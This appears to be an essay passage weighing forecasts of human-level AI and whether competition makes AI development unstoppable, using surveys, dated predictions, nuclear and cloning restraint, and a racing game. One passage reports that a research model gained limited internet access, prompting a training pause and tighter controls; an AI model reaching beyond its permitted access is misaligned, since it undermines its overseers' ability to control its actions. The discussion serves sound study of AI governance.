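The survey that skeptics cite most often is from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities. The report describes current systems as weak at long-term planning, continual learning and remembering particular events, according to The Decoder.

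This finding is good evidence that most researchers in early 2025 thought current approaches were missing something. It doesn't show that they expected a long wait for it, because the question was only about whether those approaches were enough.

A more recent survey asked about both. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers, and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

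| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI will arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% |

Of the 103 respondents, 54 said that AGI needs a breakthrough and 68 said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 19 said both. Those 19 or more consider the breakthrough necessary but not unlikely, as Good did in 1965.

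The fall from 76 to 52 percent may not mean opinion has changed, since the questions and samples differ. A self-selected group of 103 is also a poor guide to the whole field. But neither survey supports the view that most researchers consider human-level AI a remote prospect.

### Sixty years of dates

Dated predictions allow a check on this kind of expertise.

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Main basis | Result by December 2026 |
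|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer becomes chess champion within ten years | Early AI programs | Wrong, it took until 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work within twenty years | Early AI programs | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Ideas about neural networks | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Hardware | Wrong |
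| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Hardware | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Hardware | Open |
| Paul Allen and Mark Greaves | 2011 | People still wonder in 2100 whether the singularity is near | The complexity brake | Open |

Most of the early failures appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue. It doesn't show how often such predictions fail, because its compilers looked for incorrect ones.

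For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another widely. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. A forecast in that range is near enough to hold people's interest, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

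The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that AI would arrive within thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates to avoid doing the same. His main forecast, made in 1993, was that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and it was wrong. He also said he would be surprised if it arrived outside a wider window, which has four years left.

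Armstrong and Sotala's result is a reason to distrust any individual's predicted date, but it is not evidence for a long wait. Someone who said every year from 1950 that human-level AI was more than twenty years away would have been right every time until at least 2006. Their record would have been the same whether human-level AI was then a few decades or five hundred years away.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

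In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, his predicted date. The stake was $20,000 for charity. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine can't get from reading.

The rules are demanding. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

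Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported on a shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). People who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. This does not decide the bet, because a judge with two hours has many more chances to catch a mistake. Kurzweil now thinks his date may have been conservative, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*. But he could win the bet before anyone builds human-level machine intelligence, because a machine that can talk like a person for two hours may still be unable to do a person's job for a month.

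In РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), Kurzweil recalls that when he first predicted, in 1999, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, about a thousand people met at Stanford to discuss it. They thought it would happen, but in a hundred years. If his memory is right, his forecast will be closer than theirs as long as a machine passes before 2064, the midpoint between the two dates.

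Kurzweil also claims that 86 percent of his predictions have come true, but many of them are hard to score. For example, it is hard to imagine what would have disproved his forecast that by 2000 "most software will be intelligent, but it won't necessarily be called AI" (quoted in TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*).

### Recent forecasts

Forecasts about the last few years are easier to check, and experts have mostly underestimated progress. According to VentureBeat, the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, was announced in September 2026. Claude and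 Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later.

If the chance per year were constant, a forecast of 50 percent within 27 years would imply about 7 percent within three. One such surprise could be bad luck. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in 2025 the most skeptical quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 30 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, while the most optimistic quarter gave 81 percent.

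In spring 2026 the institute's experts also predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

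*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is less favorable to the leaders than Todd's scorecard. In September 2026, it counted one success among five prominent predictions whose dates had passed. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger selects the most prominent predictions and counts any that come true late as misses, while Todd considers how late they were. Both results are compatible with leaders who are usually right about the direction of progress but set their dates too early.

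Some forecasters have done well over a single year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares one group's predictions for 2025 with the results. The group, whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. This record makes their judgment of near-term progress more credible, but it is much weaker support for the 2030 date, because forecasters can't determine from benchmark scores how much work remains before machines can do everything people do.

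### Right dates and right reasons

Nobody in the long-range table has yet been proved right about human-level AI. Until roughly 2015, people who expected a long wait had the better record, and Moravec's forecast for 2010, which he based on hardware trends, had failed badly. Since then, AI has reached many milestones sooner than most experts expected, which favors the forecasters who used hardware trends. I think they are ahead on timing so far, but a stall of several decades would reverse that.

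Their reasons have held up less well than their dates. The cheap hardware Kurzweil predicted is behind his schedule, and companies got the software by training models on human writing, whereas he expected it to come from scanning brains. If a machine passes Kapor's test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right that more computing power makes better AI possible, but wrong about much of how it would happen.

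People who expected a long wait for a breakthrough were right that faster chips would not be enough, since AI also needed inventions such as the transformer and training on reasoning. But researchers found these within a few years of having the hardware to use them, so the need for new ideas did not cause a long delay.

Good, by contrast, was roughly right about the method, although he got the date wrong. A forecast can also come true for reasons the forecaster didn't give, so a correct forecast for 2029 would add only a little support to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. He based the later forecast on a projection of computing growth that actual growth has already fallen behind, and on the assumption that much greater computing power will bring correspondingly greater intelligence.

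## Whether competition makes it unstoppable

Forecasts of human-level AI usually assume that people will keep trying to build it. If governments agreed on and enforced a worldwide ban, every date that Kurzweil or the surveyed researchers gave would be too early. People who say AI development can't be stopped argue that competition makes such a ban impossible.

### Two conditional claims

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought research would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

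Vinge called the singularity inevitable before he made the argument about competition. As Fisher and Severini point out, he wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to the singularity was "not important", and he added the argument about competition only ten years later.

Some of Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence would also be hard to ban. He thought that most people working on networks and interfaces don't realize what they are contributing to, so a law against thinking machines might have to cover a lot of ordinary software.

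In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) made a more cautious claim, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This doesn't require rivalry, because even a neglected technology gets easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom gave no date and added that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

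AI's falling costs illustrate his reasoning. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 49 percent a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level about 4.2-fold each year. If they continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $750,000 in five years. Regulators who began by watching a few giant companies would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones.

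Neither claim is evidence that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Vinge's claim is conditional, and Bostrom acknowledged that a technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Someone who thinks that AI needs a discovery nobody will make can accept both claims.

Bostrom also acknowledged that people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. We can hardly test this against history, because a technology that people have avoided for forty years might still appear in four hundred. Vinge's claim that a ban changes only who develops a technology first is easier to test.

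### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. These cases can show whether anyone ever resists a strong incentive, but not how common that is, because the researchers went looking for restraint.

Nuclear power is a well-documented example. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had shut all four of its reactors by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In September 2026, the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares the way for new reactors but doesn't authorize any (*40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The government expects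 demand for electricity to rise, partly because of data centers.

Italy has therefore held back from nuclear power for almost forty years. The government elected in 2008 put the cost at more than €50 billion, or about €2.4 billion a year since the referendum. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that closing more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

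The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. It estimates that generating a fifth of the country's electricity with cheaply built nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

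France meanwhile went ahead and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Vinge was right that others would take up what Italy refused, and Italy imports nuclear power from its neighbors. But for decades competition didn't force Italians to change their minds, and they paid more for electricity instead. Italy's example is less reassuring about AI, because an intelligence explosion in France would change Italian life far more than French reactors have. To prevent a singularity, every country capable of starting one would have to hold back.

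Opposition to nuclear power also slowed the technology itself. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them, until construction slowed around 1970 and builders had fewer chances to learn. Bostrom's neglected technologies may therefore take a very long time to become easy. The same applies to the $750,000 training run. AI's costs are falling largely because companies spend so much on chips and research, so a ban that stopped this spending would also slow the fall in costs that threatens to undermine the ban.

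Nearly everyone held back from human reproductive cloning. In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2013 others cloned human embryos. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Greely (2020) wrote that he knew of nobody who had made a cloned baby in the seven years since, or even announced a plan to make one.

Laws can't be the whole explanation, because many countries have never banned it, as Greely notes. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty in 2001. Countries argued for four years, largely about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly then passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, considered a treaty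 from 2008 to 2011 without reaching agreement.

A more likely explanation is that few people want a clone badly enough. Cloning often fails in animals, and a doctor who produced a sick child would be disgraced. People probably give up little by not cloning, since most infertile couples have other options.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that genetic manipulation of humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries avoid it without any explicit agreement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found that 75 of 106 countries prohibit inheritable changes to the human genome and that none permits them. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies anyway, he went to prison, and no race followed. However, a genetically improved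 child would need about twenty years to grow up before making the country more competitive, while an AI company can start selling a better model on the day it is ready.

Biological weapons come closer to the military rivalry that Vinge had in mind. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them only as a plausible case that its researchers have not investigated. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a convention against such weapons. The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

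Vinge would have predicted the cheating, but not that the secret program would never give the Soviet Union a usable advantage, or that the United States would not restart its own program when it found out. The United States has gone without biological weapons for 57 years and given up little by doing so, because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. AI would be much harder to give up, since it has so many uses besides war. Inspectors would face a similar problem with both, though. A vaccine laboratory can look like a weapons laboratory, and AI Impacts notes that a data center training an AI system may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

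The same essay advises caution about these cases because it's often unclear who would have profited. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but nobody could charge the whole world for the service. The historical cases show that people don't always develop whatever is valuable, but none involved a technology as profitable to its developers as AI might be, since AI companies can charge their customers.

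### When it makes sense to race

Vinge assumed that anyone who expects a rival to build a powerful machine has a reason to build it first. Grace tested this with simple games between two players. A player gives up 1 unit to build. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, unless the machine destroys them both, in which case each loses 10. The table shows the average result for one player.

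| Chance that building destroys both | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

If there is no danger, each side should build regardless of what its rival does, which is the race Vinge described. If destruction is certain, neither side should build, even if its rival does. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, each side should do the same as its rival. With these payoffs, building is always best when that chance is below 45 percent, and never best when it is above 90 percent.

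Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the results depend heavily on them. She reports that in surveys the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, a level of risk at which this game would favor building whatever the rival does. But if destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the danger exceeds about 8 percent. From there up to 90 percent, the best choice again depends on the rival.

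In such cases, believing that the race is inevitable can make it happen. At 50 percent danger in the original game, it makes sense to build if you think your rival is more than 20 percent likely to build. Two governments that suspected each other would therefore both build, confirming each other's suspicions. If they had trusted each other, both could have held back.

Fisher and Severini see this feedback in AI as a whole. They call it a "competition explosion" and propose adding it to the mechanisms that could produce a singularity. They also think that admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more freedom to choose.

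Competition can bring in money and people, but it can't produce a machine that is impossible to build. Medieval rulers paid alchemists partly for fear that their rivals would get gold first, but the alchemists never made any. Competition also doesn't explain why every company builds AI, because one that considers AI safe and profitable would build it even without rivals.

### Restraint and competition in 2026

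Several events in 2026 showed that companies and governments can interrupt AI development. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

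Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that pace, losing eleven days of progress would shorten a model's time horizon by about 7 percent. OpenAI did not fall noticeably behind. In November, Epoch AI reported that the company's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best public model. A company can evidently pause briefly and keep up, even in a close race, but this is little evidence of whether it could do so after a two-year pause.

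The US Commerce Department also intervened on June 12, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. The episode showed that a government can take a leading model off the market at short notice, but Anthropic had already built these models.

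A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. If that estimate is right, hardware controls can slow a capable developer considerably. But the rule is also part of the competition, because the United States is holding back a rival rather than itself.

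Local opposition has grown too. On November 3, American voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in 10 states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so their votes don't show that they want to prevent a singularity, but the votes could still slow one down. The American movement against nuclear power also began with local protests, including one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s.

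In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

The evidence for the effect of competition is also strong. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited this decision in a statement that the Center for AI Safety organized before the company sold shares to the public. Vinge expected competition to defeat promises to stop alone. Because Anthropic has presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, its decision is stronger evidence than the same decision by a company that had never made such a promise.

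AI companies and their investors also have a lot to lose. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, the most in history, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buyers were already spending about $60 billion a quarter on AI chips at the end of 2025. AI Impacts estimates that the United States forgoes about $46 billion a year in financial and climate benefits by not replacing coal with nuclear power. Governments have passed up large gains before, but AI companies and their shareholders have much more money at stake and know exactly who would lose it.

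### Delaying, redirecting and preventing

Grace distinguishes between slowing AI down in general, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, and halting particular kinds of work until they are safe, possibly permanently. People who call a technology unstoppable often treat every form of restraint as an attempt to prevent it forever.

Most of the restraint in 2026 delayed or redirected work. OpenAI lost eleven days and changed how it trains its models. A town that rejects a data center may only send it to another town, but if enough towns refuse, construction slows everywhere. Of the measures described here, only the proposed ban on superintelligence aims at prevention, and it would apply to a single country.

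Vinge allowed that people could influence the singularity's direction. He compared it to an avalanche, which small actions set off but people may be unable to stop, and wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Bostrom thought the results of new capabilities could depend on the order in which people develop them and on the laws and institutions in place at the time.

Prevention is much harder because it has to work in every capable country and keep working. Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over decades, and falling costs would probably raise that risk, since smaller groups could afford to break the ban. But monitoring might improve, and an accident could strengthen public support for the ban, as Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened opposition to reactors.

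Even a ban that eventually failed could delay a singularity by decades. If the world held back from human-level AI for as long as Italy has held back from nuclear power, a singularity that would have come in 2045 would instead come in about 2084, after most of today's adults had died.
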